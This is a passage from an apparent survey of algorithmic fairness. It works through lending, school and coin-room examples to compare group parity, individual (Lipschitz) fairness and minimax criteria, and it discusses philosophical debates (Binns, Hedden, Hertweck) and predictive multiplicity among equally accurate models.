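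Dwork and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a population in which 10% of people belong to a protected minority. Nine-tenths of the minority have low credit scores, and so do an equal number of majority members. A bank shows one loan offer to people with high scores and a worse one to people with low scores. If the bank must also satisfy parity, low-scoring members of the minority have to do about as well as the majority, most of whom have high scores. Low-scoring members of the majority must then do equally well, because they are similar to the low-scoring minority, so almost everybody ends up with the same chance of getting the better offer.

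Without a parity requirement, a bank that wants to avoid the minority could replace the worse offer with a hostile message to everyone with a low score. This would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, without treating any two similar people differently.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise they call fair affirmative action. It requires parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes that condition between groups. They think this is reasonable when comparisons across groups are less reliable than comparisons within them.

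In the running example, the lender first matches each person in B with a lottery over the people in A. Taken together, the lotteries must cover A evenly, similar people in B must get similar lotteries, and the average distance between a person and their match must be as small as possible. The lender then finds the most accurate individually fair rule for A alone, counting the errors it will cause in B as well. Each person in B receives the same treatment as the person their lottery picks from A.

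B's strong files match A's strong files. A has only 20 weak files, so most of the other 80 people in B have to match with someone in A with a strong or thin file. The matching with the smallest total distance pairs B's weak files with A's weak files 45% of the time and B's thin files with them 5% of the time. A gap of more than 40 percentage points would break the condition within B, where thin and weak files are 0.4 apart. The best rule for A is still to accept strong and thin files and refuse weak ones. In B, people with strong files therefore always get a loan, those with thin files get one 95% of the time, and those with weak files get one 55% of the time.

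The lender now accepts 80% of each group, and nobody in A is worse off than under the baseline. It makes about 64 errors, the fewest possible for any rule that satisfies parity and keeps the condition within each group. But about 48 of B's 80 loans go to people who default, and it is doubtful whether those loans help them.

A person with a weak file has a 55% chance of a loan in B and none in A, although the distance between two people with weak files is zero. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on such breaches of individual fairness. The breach for each person in B is the largest amount by which the difference in treatment between them and anyone in A exceeds the distance between the two. The average breach is at most the average distance in the matching. Here the average breach is 0.44 and the average distance is 0.61.

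The lender could also satisfy parity by dropping all comparisons between groups. Dwork and colleagues prefer their method because it still takes the distances between members of different groups into account when it matches people. This protects against a lender who picks the wrong members of B to discredit the group. They also allow removing B's errors from the calculation, so that the lender has no say in how people in B are treated. They leave overlapping groups as an open problem.

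### When the cheapest route to parity breaks individual fairness

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, study how a lender who already has a score for everyone can achieve parity, meaning the same distribution of scores in both groups, while changing the scores as little as possible. If the lender measures change by the average squared difference, the best method is to rank people within their own group and give each person the average of the two groups' scores at that rank.

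| Rank within own group | Score in A | Score in B | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Next 30% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Next 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Next 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Bottom 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the running example, many applicants have the same score, so a lottery has to settle their ranks. Everyone in B with a strong file keeps a score of 0.9, but their counterparts in A end up with 0.72 on average. All applicants with strong files started with the same score, so a metric based on scores puts them at distance zero. Multiplying the distances by a larger number doesn't help, because zero stays zero.

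Xu and Strohmer prove that this always happens when the adjustment applies to every possible score in every group, unless the scores already satisfy parity. Stopping partway along the route that changes scores the least doesn't solve the problem, because people with equal scores still end up with different ones. Adding random noise with an average of zero doesn't solve it either, because their expected scores still differ.

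The result depends on leaving group membership out of the metric. If the metric can treat two people with the same score as dissimilar because they belong to different groups, the proof no longer applies.

A looser version of individual fairness leaves more room to adjust scores. It requires only that people whose original scores are within ε of each other receive adjusted scores within δ of each other, so people with equal scores may be treated somewhat differently. The adjusted scores meet this requirement if no score moves by more than (δ − ε)/2, because two people who start at most ε apart then end up at most δ apart.

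Suppose ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.25. Each score can then safely move by up to 0.1, but the largest move in the table is 0.35. Xu and Strohmer's theorem guarantees that the lender can go 0.1/0.35, or 29%, of the way to parity, which would reduce the gap between the groups' average scores from 0.37 to 0.26. In this example, the lender could go about 71% of the way and reduce the gap to 0.11. The guarantee is lower because it also has to hold when two similar people both move as far as possible in opposite directions, and no such pair exists here.

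### Inequality between groups and within them

Another way to compare the criteria is to put them on one scale. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrow a measure that economists use for income inequality. They assign each person a benefit *b* of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved loan and 0 for a wrongly refused one. If μ is the average benefit among *n* people, overall unfairness is

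(1/2*n*) Σ [(*bᵢ*/μ)² − 1].

This measure is zero when everybody has the same benefit, and it splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if each person received their group's average benefit, and the within-group part is the rest.

A group's average benefit is 1 plus its acceptance rate minus its base rate. Under the baseline, this is 1.09 in A and 0.86 in B. The lender can equalize the averages by making as many loans in each group as there are repayers, 71 in A and 34 in B, starting with the strongest files. Alternatively, it can keep A's 80 loans and raise B's to 43.

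| Rule | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| 71 loans in A, 34 in B | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 80 loans in A, 43 in B | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

Both changes increase inequality within groups, but only the first noticeably increases total inequality. So closing the gap between groups can make individuals' treatment more unequal overall, and the size of the increase depends on how the lender closes the gap.

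Speicher and colleagues also prove a general result about the rule with the least total unfairness among all rules that meet some accuracy requirement. If another rule that meets the requirement has a smaller between-group part, its within-group part must be larger by at least as much, because otherwise its total would be lower. Minimising only the between-group part therefore increases the total, unless the two goals select rules with the same between-group part.

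They tested this on COMPAS data about 5,786 defendants, using logistic regression and five facts about each person. The positive decision was a prediction that the defendant would not reoffend. They trained models with an increasingly strict constraint meant to equalise false negative rates between white and non-white defendants, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. As the between-group part of unfairness fell, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Total unfairness also rose as the constraint tightened from 80% to 60% of its starting value.

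In another test on the same data, Speicher and colleagues varied the share of defendants who got the positive decision. For logistic regression, total unfairness reached nearly 0.6, while the part between groups defined by race and gender never exceeded about 0.01. The between-group part is bound to be small when there are few groups, because individual benefits range from 0 to 2 while averages over large groups are usually close together. Its small size therefore doesn't mean that the gap between groups is unimportant. Speicher and colleagues show that the between-group part grows as the groups become narrower, and that it accounts for all of the unfairness when each person is a separate group.

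Their measure also differs from the Lipschitz condition in that it compares what people get with what they turn out to deserve, and needs no similarity metric. The experiment therefore shows a conflict between equality across groups and equality among individuals, but doesn't test whether similar people get similar treatment.

### Methods that combine the criteria

Many researchers have built models that aim for both kinds of fairness. According to *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, about 60% of these methods intervene during training. A common approach is to minimise

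prediction loss + λ₁ × (unfairness between groups) + λ₂ × (unfairness between similar people).

Raising λ₁ moves the model towards equal group rates, and raising λ₂ makes it treat neighbours more alike. Other methods change only decisions close to the threshold, where the model is least certain. The review found little practical guidance on choosing such settings.

The evidence for these methods is also narrow. The three most common datasets in the experiments are COMPAS, American census records about income, and German credit records, each used in roughly a fifth of the studies. Only 56% of the methods have public code, and only one study systematically compares fairness, accuracy and the computation required.

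Tightening one criterion doesn't always worsen the other. In Zuo and Khalili's experiment on law students, the strictest setting for individual fairness also narrowed the gap between racial groups' acceptance rates.

### Groups that are harder to predict

Some conflicts arise even without a requirement of similar treatment. *No-Free-Fairness* considers a group whose members' outcomes are partly unpredictable, so that no rule can bring the group's average loss below a certain minimum. If all groups must have the same average loss, the overall average can't be lower than that minimum either. In the running example, B's error rate can't fall below 18%, so equal error rates mean an overall rate of at least 18%, compared with 15.5% under the baseline.

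The theorem also covers partial equality. If A's error rate is a fraction *r* of B's, for *r* up to 1, the overall error rate is at least *r* × 18%. The paper applies the same reasoning to models that are too simple to serve a group well, since their limitations also impose a minimum error. The resulting bound can be loose. When the lender can't see group membership, the bound is still 18%, but the lowest equal error rate the lender can achieve is 24.1%.

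The paper's conclusion that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair" is too strong. If both groups had the same minimum error rate, a lender who could see group membership could use the most accurate rule for each group, and their error rates would be equal with no loss of accuracy. The conflict comes from the difference between the groups' minimums, not from unpredictability alone.

### When places are scarce

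The lender in the running example can make as many loans as it likes. The conflict is sharper when the number of places is fixed, because giving one person a place denies it to someone else. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies this case. It measures a group's success by the share of its members who both receive a place and benefit from it. Its version of minimax fairness, called max-min fairness, maximizes the success of the least successful group.

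Max-min fairness and equal opportunity recommend the same allocation when the groups have equal base rates, extra places would always help each group, there are places for fewer than half the population, and the decision-maker can adjust its rule separately for each group. Both criteria then equalise the groups' successes.

Max-min fairness can be very wasteful when the decision-maker knows much more about one group. For example, suppose two schools have 200 pupils each and share a special programme with ten places. In each school, 20 pupils would benefit. The first school's records identify them exactly, while the second's give no information, so each of its pupils has a 10% chance of benefiting. Giving all ten places to the first school would help ten pupils. Max-min fairness gives the first school less than one place on average and the second about nine, so that an average of about 0.9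 pupils benefit in each school, or fewer than two in total.

Positive-rate parity would give each school five places and help 5.5 pupils on average. Max-min fairness and equal opportunity are therefore more demanding than parity here, and they favour the group about which less is known. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this happens whenever the predictions identify more people with high chances in one group than in the other. They also show that the loss has no upper limit. If only 1% of pupils in each school would benefit, and the first school could identify at least ten of them, max-min fairness would help about 0.2 pupils instead of ten.

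A pupil in the first school who is certain to benefit has a 4.5% chance of a place, the same as every pupil in the second school, even though each pupil there has only a 10% chance of benefiting.

Bachmat and Livni Navon suggest two alternatives that limit the loss. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' successes, weighted by group size. For two groups of equal size and accurate predictions, it achieves at least half of the greatest possible benefit. "Achievable equal opportunity" compares each group's successes with the number it could have had with every place. In the example, the first school could have had ten successes and the second only one. Giving each school the same fraction of its total means five places each, which is also the proportionally fair allocation. With *m* groups, this criterion achieves at least 1/*m* of the greatest possible benefit.

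### When the conflicts disappear

If both groups contain the same mix of people, the earthmover distance between them is zero, and every individually fair rule satisfies parity. Equal base rates alone don't guarantee this. The two schools have the same base rate, but if the distance between two pupils is the difference in their chances of benefiting, the earthmover distance between the schools is 0.18. The first school has a few pupils who are certain to benefit and many who are certain not to, while every pupil in the second has a chance somewhere in between.

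Perfect prediction removes most of the remaining conflicts. A lender that predicts repayment perfectly makes no errors, so it satisfies both equalised odds and minimax fairness. Its rule is also individually fair if the metric sets the distance between repayers and defaulters to 1. It satisfies parity only if the groups have equal base rates.

A regulator can also remove the conflict by changing the metric. Dwork and colleagues suggest treating the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group, because unequal access to resources may have kept the former from developing their potential. Xu and Strohmer point out that the method of reaching parity with the least loss of accuracy already treats people alike if they have the same rank within their own groups. If the metric compared people by that rank, the distance between the groups would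 be zero, and individual fairness would guarantee parity.

Under that metric, some people in B with a 30% chance of repaying would count as similar to people in A with a 90% chance. The regulator would need a reason to believe that this difference reflects unequal opportunities or errors in the data, and that a lender should disregard it. Some researchers, including Reuben Binns, think disagreements of this kind explain the apparent conflict between group and individual fairness better than any clash of principles does.

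## Whether the conflict is one of moral principle

When two groups differ, a lender often can't both equalise their rates and treat similar people similarly. This arithmetical conflict doesn't show whether people who prefer different criteria hold different moral principles, or share their principles and disagree about the facts.

Binns (2020) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that individual and group fairness rest on the same moral principles. He imagines an employer whose model for choosing interviewees favours men. The employer adjusts the model, and a man who loses his interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. Researchers usually describe this as a conflict between group fairness for the women and individual fairness for the man.

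### Binns's argument

Individual fairness seems to rest on consistency, Aristotle's principle that like cases deserve like treatment. Binns starts from the premise that consistency gives no reason to prefer either kind of measure, because it doesn't specify which similarities count. A man and a woman with identical exam results are alike only if we ignore gender. Some critics call the principle "empty" for this reason, and Fleisher's circularity objection to similarity metrics is much the same.

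The next premise is that both kinds of measure can serve the same egalitarian aims. Binns focuses on luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from bad luck instead of people's own choices. Group fairness is the obvious way to pursue that aim, but a similarity metric can do it too. If two applicants have the same exam score but one sat the exam in a second language, the metric's designer can count that applicant as better qualified. The metric then corrects for bad luck without equalising any group rate.

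Finally, Binns argues that each family of measures has a version to suit either view of where a gap between groups came from.

| Assumed source of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity metric using raw scores | Calibration within groups |
| Unjust structures | Similarity metric adjusted for group | Positive-rate parity |

Suppose a college decides that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from a disadvantaged group by an average of 100 points. It can add 100 points to their scores before comparing applicants, or it can require equal acceptance rates. If it instead thinks the score gap comes from differences in effort, it can compare raw scores or require calibration.

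Binns concludes that the usual conflict is between people who compare raw scores and people who want positive-rate parity, and that they disagree about where the disadvantage arose. An individual fairness metric that adjusts for group would conflict with calibration instead, and the individual measure would then be the one that corrects for injustice. In the COMPAS dispute, both of the conflicting criteria were group criteria.

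The measures in each row match only loosely, though. Suppose everyone in both groups would have scored 1500, but adversity cost half of the disadvantaged group 200 points and the other half nothing. Adding the group's average loss of 100 points to each member's score gives half of them 1400 and half 1600. With a cutoff at 1450, the college accepts everyone in the other group but only half of the disadvantaged group. The adjustment therefore fails to produce parity, even though both measures rest on the same belief about injustice.

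### What the data show

Binns links the rows of his table to two "worldviews" from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). The paper distinguishes what decision-makers would like to know about people from what they can measure. A college might care about applicants' grit but have only their scores on a questionnaire. Grit belongs to what the paper calls the construct space, and the questionnaire score to the observed space. Each space has its own measure of how far apart two people are.

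Under the worldview "what you see is what you get", the true distance between any two people differs from the measured distance by at most some small ε. Under "we're all equal", the earthmover distance between any two groups is close to zero in the construct space, which represents people's true attributes, so a large gap in measured scores must come from the way the college measures. Friedler and colleagues use the term structural bias for measurement that distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. They cite research showing that the SAT's verbal questions work differently for African-American students, which makes the scores a doubtful measure of those students' ability.

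If what you see is what you get, a rule that keeps close to the measured distances will treat truly similar people similarly, because the total error is at most the sum of the measurement error and the rule's own error. If measurement changes a distance by at most 0.01 and the rule changes it by at most 0.02, the total change is at most 0.03. If we're all equal, a rule that gives groups the same outcomes preserves the equality that existed before measurement. Each kind of rule fails under the other assumption. When the groups really differ, a rule that equalizes outcomes gives some members of the more capable group worse decisions than less capable members of the other. A rule that follows the measured distances carries any measurement bias into its decisions.

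The running example assumes that its repayment figures are true. Suppose instead that 66 of the 100 people in each group would pay late, and that the bank's clerks overlook this for 37 people in A but record all the other late payers as defaulters. The bank's records would show base rates of 71% and 34%, as in the example, even though both groups paid late at the same rate. Whether this happened is a question of fact, and an audit of the clerks might settle it.

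But Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to mean that the groups may really differ, but the decision-maker treats them as if they didn't because the difference comes from things people can't control, such as the quality of their local school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. The readings are morally far apart, though, since no audit could refute a decision to disregard a real difference. In the running example as it stands, 71 people in A and 34 in B really would repay, so only this reading could justify parity.

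The college also has to choose which quality to measure, and better measurement can't settle that choice. It might care about applicants' achievement when they apply, their potential at birth, or what they would have been like if their class backgrounds had been equal. Friedler and colleagues draw here on John Roemer, who suggests that people's worldviews differ partly over when in a person's life the playing field should be level, and when that person's own efforts should start to count.

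People who share a worldview can still end up with different criteria. Binns pairs the view that the data are accurate with calibration, but Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, pair it with equalised odds. They test whether the gap between groups in positive decisions is larger than the real gap between them. The baseline rule fails this test because its threshold turns a 37-point gap in repayment into a 60-point gap in loans, even though its scores are calibrated. Under equalised odds, the gap in loans equals the gap in repayment multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the example that is 37 × 0.47, or 17 points, and it can never exceed 37.

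Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is often true in practice. They define intermediate worldviews with an adjustable amount of bias in the data. These are more realistic, but using them requires estimating that amount.

### Who should bear the cost

Binns says that rejected applicants with better raw scores can't complain of unfairness unless they reject the assumption that the groups are equal. But people who accept that assumption can still disagree about who should pay for the resulting losses. Suppose everyone agrees that people in B with thin files default more often because employers long kept the group out of steady jobs. Lending to all 40 of them would still lead to 28 defaults. The bank's owners could absorb the losses, other borrowers could pay higher interest, or the government could guarantee the loans. A shareholder can accept this explanation for the defaults and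 still deny that the bank should pay.

When places are limited, the burden falls on particular people. The man who lost his interview can agree that the women faced greater obstacles and still ask why he should make up for obstacles he didn't create. There may be a good answer, but further facts about where the disadvantage arose would not provide it.

Binns acknowledges that the question of how far decision-makers are responsible for correcting inequalities may be even more politically fraught than the question of what caused them. His argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that people who disagree about fairness needn't divide into supporters of individual fairness and supporters of group fairness. They may still disagree about moral principle.

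Egalitarians also disagree among themselves. Some regard natural talent as a matter of luck, like inherited wealth, while others think people may keep what their talents earn. Some think a person who gives up a lucrative career to help others shouldn't end up much worse off for it, even though the choice was free. The handbook chapter *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that people can share an abstract idea of fairness and disagree about how to realise it.

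In the talk abstract *Algorithms, Fairness, and Social Justice*, the legal scholar Ben Eidelson (2020) describes objections to algorithms that grow stronger as predictions improve, whereas most objections concern mistakes. If injustice has shaped who has merit, an algorithm that identifies merit accurately will reward the people whom injustice favoured. Eidelson distinguishes the charge that an algorithm compounds past injustice from the charge that it sustains injustice into the future. A lender could respond to the second charge by offering small loans that let people build a credit history, without conceding that it owes anyone compensation for the past.

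### The claim to be judged as an individual

The man who lost his interview might also object that the employer treated him as an example of his sex. Women have long made the same complaint. The chapter *Differences that make a difference* gives the hypothetical example of a well-qualified young woman who protests "Don't judge me by my group!" to an employer who worries that women tend to leave jobs to raise children, which she has never considered doing.

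Justice in the particular case, known in German law as *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, seems to be a principle that could separate individual fairness from group fairness. Binns traces it to another remark of Aristotle's, that we can't always speak correctly about human behaviour in general terms.

But Binns argues that an individually fair model doesn't provide it. The model gives everyone with the same features the same answer, based on how earlier people with those features turned out. Under the baseline, the lender refuses all 40 people in B with thin files because their repayment rate is 30%, and it treats the 12 who would have repaid the same as the other 28. Binns therefore sees individual fairness as group generalisation with very small groups. He suggests that if justice requires looking at each case afresh, perhaps we shouldn't use machine learning for such decisions at all.

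Human judges may not avoid generalisation either. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that supposedly individual evidence is useful only because of generalisations behind it. An employer who trusts a glowing reference, for instance, relies on experience of how other people with glowing references performed. If every judgement generalises, the claim to be judged as an individual can't be a claim to be judged without generalisation. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) collects several accounts of what else the claim might mean.

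Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks treating people as individuals requires judging them accurately, using all the relevant information reasonably available. On this account, the 12 refused repayers have a complaint if the lender could easily have looked at their rent payments. The account also seems to support using group membership, which reduces the lender's mistakes from 47 to 31. For Eidelson, treating people as individuals means seeing them as partly the product of the choices they have made in shaping their own lives. On this view, a record of paying rent on time would count for more than membership of B, however well each predicts repayment. Sarah Moss asks only that the decision-maker keep in mind that this person may be an exception to the statistics. A lender might do this by letting refused applicants submit further evidence.

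Viganò and colleagues propose distinguishing instead between predictions based on a person's own history and predictions based on other people's. One car insurer might set a driver's premium using only that driver's record, while another uses data about thousands of drivers of similar age and sex. Both generalise, but only the second charges a careful driver for what other people did. In an earlier interview study, some participants accepted predictions based on someone's own past behaviour but objected to predictions based on other people's.

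A thin file contains little history, and for most important decisions nobody has enough data about one person. A court can't release the same defendant many times to see how often they reoffend. Viganò and colleagues accept that prediction from other people's data is sometimes justified, because stronger reasons can outweigh a person's claim to be judged as an individual. An emergency doctor, for example, should use statistics about a patient's race if doing so improves the chance of saving that patient's life.

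In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen connects the claim with control. Jorgensen accepts statistical prediction only if citizens can anticipate which facts will count against them and can avoid those facts by their own actions. Many current tools would have difficulty passing this test. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, lists parental neglect, experience of domestic violence and the criminality of relatives among the facts that can raise an offender's risk score. A person neglected as a child could not have avoided the neglect.

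These accounts can conflict. An applicant can't avoid belonging to B, so Jorgensen's test, if we applied it to lending, would rule out information that Lippert-Rasmussen's account seems to require. None of the accounts matches the Lipschitz condition, which compares two people, because they all concern what a decision-maker should consider about one person.

### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) proposes a more radical solution to the conflict. He argues that unequal group rates need not be unfair to anyone, so we lose nothing by violating most group criteria.

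Hedden's example is a guessing game. Each person is randomly given a coin and randomly sent to room A or room B. Every coin is labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the label, reports that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. To keep the figures simple, Hedden assumes the share of coins that land heads exactly matches the labelled chances.

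| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share whose coins land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

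The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems don't explain these gaps. The gaps arise because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B have close to even odds. The predictor ignores the rooms, uses the one relevant fact about each person, and is as accurate as any predictor could be. Hedden considers it perfectly fair, though it violates ten of the eleven group criteria he examines, including positive-rate parity and both halves of equalised odds. On his view, none of those ten can be necessary for fairness, which leaves only calibration within groups.

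Minimax fairness isn't one of the eleven criteria, but Hedden's predictor satisfies it, since no method could be wrong about fewer than 40% of the people in room B. If the distance between two people is the difference between their coins' chances, the predictor's scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Its predictions of heads or tails violate the condition, because people with 0.6 and 0.4 coins get opposite predictions at a distance of only 0.2. Anyone who agrees that the predictor is perfectly fair therefore also has reason to doubt that predictions must meet this condition to be fair.

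Hedden argues that adding prizes and penalties to the guesses about coins wouldn't make the predictor unfair to anyone because of their room. This is his reply to the objection that the guesses can't be unfair because nothing depends on them. He also notes that some philosophers think a belief can wrong a person by itself. In 1995 the African-American historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman took him for staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Her belief seems objectionable even apart from the request.

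The argument doesn't depend on coins either. It also applies to any group of real people and any calibrated algorithm that predicts, say, whether they will reoffend. If the people are sent to two rooms at random, the error rates in the rooms may differ, depending on who goes where. There may be much injustice in how these people came to have the features that the algorithm uses, but the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

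Hedden finds it plausible that calibration is necessary for fairness but doesn't claim to have proved it. He also describes a case where calibration conflicts with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. A predictor can then give calibrated scores only by judging people by their room. If fairness required both, no predictor could be fair here. Hedden would rather give up the requirement to ignore group membership.

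Hedden's argument is compatible with correcting injustice, but he prefers to do so without changing the predictions. He gives the analogy of a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour, which hurts poorer people most. The city could exempt them, or it could keep the charge and cut taxes for everyone on a low income. Hedden prefers the tax cut because it reduces inequality without making the charge less effective against traffic. Similarly, a court might keep its risk scores accurate and apply different thresholds to different groups, or a government might pay reparations. He recognises that such policies are often politically impossible, and that there may then be good reason to change or abandon a fair algorithm because of its effects.

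### Replies to Hedden

Rooms are very unlike races, since nobody has oppressed people for being in room B and being there doesn't affect anyone's coin. Hedden concedes this and answers that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness in general. That is correct, but a criterion could still be necessary for some predictions or some groups.

Viganò and colleagues develop this reply by comparing Hedden's inference to finding a healthy red whale of one type and concluding that whales of another type can be healthy without being blue. The label on a coin describes only that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other defendants. They hold that using other people's records in this way is wrong unless something justifies it. Better predictions might justify it, for example by raising the chance of preventing a serious wrong from 60%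 to 80%. But perhaps they do so only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, and equalised odds might make it proportionate.

This shows that Hedden hasn't ruled out equalised odds for ordinary predictions, but it doesn't show that fairness requires equalised odds. Viganò and colleagues say they don't know which criterion, if any, is right. Hedden's version with real people is also harder to set aside, because the predictions can come from an algorithm trained on other people's records. The better answer to that version is probably that nobody wanted equal rates for groups like randomly filled rooms.

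Defenders of equalised odds could also change what counts as an error. If a "heads person" is someone whose coin favours heads, however it lands, Hedden's predictor makes no errors in either room and so satisfies equalised odds. In the running example, however, the same change would count people in B with thin files as non-repayers because their chance of repaying is 30%. The baseline would then make no errors either, even though 12 of these people would have repaid.

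Others challenge calibration, the criterion that Hedden does not reject. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we don't consider a lack of calibration to be unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If he is right, perhaps no statistical criterion is necessary for fairness.

The criteria might still be useful as evidence, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. Hedden accepts that unequal rates can be a sign that an algorithm relies on group membership or a stand-in for it.

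### Justice for individuals, mistakes across groups

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, fit this evidence into a larger theory. Theories of distributive justice mostly concern what each individual should get, though Rawls is a partial exception because he illustrates his difference principle with social classes. Real institutions never achieve the ideal distribution, so we also need to know who suffers when they fall short. Hertweck and colleagues think group criteria are a way to check this. They call it structural injustice when departures from justice fall unfairly on one group.

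Suppose 100 students all deserve a B in an exam, and the teacher gives a C to each of the five who belong to a group he dislikes. The grading is nearly perfect when measured over individuals, since 95% of students get the grade they deserve. Only a comparison of the groups reveals the bias. If a bank clerk instead tosses a coin for every loan, every group has the same chance of getting one, but many individuals who deserve a loan are refused. A decision-maker therefore has to test for both individual and group fairness.

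The same reasoning applies if justice means giving priority to the worst off. Suppose hourly wages of €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 could be distributed in two ways among six equally talented and motivated people, three of them from a marginalised group. In one, members of the two groups alternate up the scale; in the other, the marginalised group has the three lowest wages. The worst-off person gets €10 either way, and each rank above also gets the same wage, so even leximin ranks the two distributions equally. Hertweck and colleagues think that anybody who cares about structural injustice should prefer the alternating one.

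They therefore criticise minimax fairness between groups, because focusing on the group with the worst average can overlook the worst-off individuals if they belong to a group that does well on the whole. They suggest checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5% of people. The baseline lender would do badly on a similar test, because 16 of the 18 applicants who would repay but are refused belong to B.

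In Hedden's rooms, too, the mistakes fall mostly on one group, with 8 in room B and 4 in room A, but nobody has suffered an injustice. The two positions are still compatible, because Hertweck and colleagues treat a difference between groups as a hint of structural injustice that needs further investigation. In their coin-toss case, they clear the bank clerk of bias because group membership had no causal influence on who got a loan.

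The conflict can still arise under Hertweck and colleagues' theory, because the distribution that comes closest to justice for individuals may still leave mistakes that fall heavily on a single group. They accept that the two aims may then need trading off, and that how to balance them is a moral question. They also leave open whether mistakes must be equally common in every group or only rare enough in each, which is the old dispute about levelling down.

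### Outside the algorithm

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution, and argues that a single formal criterion is enough for procedural fairness. As with Hedden's proposal, the moral disagreement about who deserves what would remain, but it would no longer be about whether the procedure discriminates.

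Others think the choice of criterion matters less than it seems. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, blames the apparent impossibility on the habit of analysing decision procedures in isolation. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that the debate about making algorithms fair is misdirected, because the statistical properties of algorithms are only loosely connected to what happens to people. On this view, we have to look at the organisations that use them.

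The statistics are still relevant despite Narayanan's argument. Amsterdam discovered the reversed bias in its corrected model by counting errors. An organisation that wanted to help the 12 people in B whom the lender wrongly refuses, perhaps by hearing appeals or offering smaller loans, would still have to decide how much it was willing to lose on the 28 who look just like them.

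## Accurate models that disagree about the same person

Among the people in B with thin files, the lender in the running example can't tell the 12 who would repay from the 28 who wouldn't. With more information it could train a model to separate them, but several models might do this equally well and still pick out different people.

Suppose the lender gets fuller records for eight applicants with thin files, and two models give these decisions:

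| Applicant | Group | Would repay? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | A | Yes | Loan | Refusal |
| Alan | A | Yes | Refusal | Loan |
| Amy | A | No | Refusal | Refusal |
| Abe | A | No | Refusal | Refusal |
| Bea | B | Yes | Loan | Refusal |
| Bob | B | Yes | Refusal | Loan |
| Beth | B | No | Refusal | Refusal |
| Bill | B | No | Refusal | Refusal |

Each model lends to half of the repayers in each group and to none of the defaulters, so it is wrong about a quarter of each group. Both satisfy positive-rate parity and equalised odds, and they tie on the minimax criterion because their highest group errors are the same. Individual fairness distinguishes them only if the metric places Ada and Alan, or Bea and Bob, at different distances from somebody else. Whether Bob gets a loan depends on which model the lender uses.

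Model multiplicity occurs when several models are about equally accurate but decide differently about the same people. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines it more generally, as two models being close on every chosen measure of performance but far apart on something else, such as their predictions, explanations or fairness.

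### Three measures

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures of disagreement among models of a given type whose error rates are within a tolerance ε of the best model's. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one of these models disagrees with the best one. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the decision-maker replaced the best model with one other model from this set.

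Their illustration has 100 people in four types of 25, defined by two yes-or-no facts. A person has the outcome if exactly one of the facts is true. A linear model, which adds up points for each fact and compares the total with a cutoff, can't get all four types right. Four linear models each get three types right, and each is wrong about a different type. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because every person's prediction depends on which model is chosen.

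When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong, so their disagreements can't outnumber their combined errors. If the best model is wrong about a share *R* of people, the discrepancy is therefore at most 2*R* + ε.

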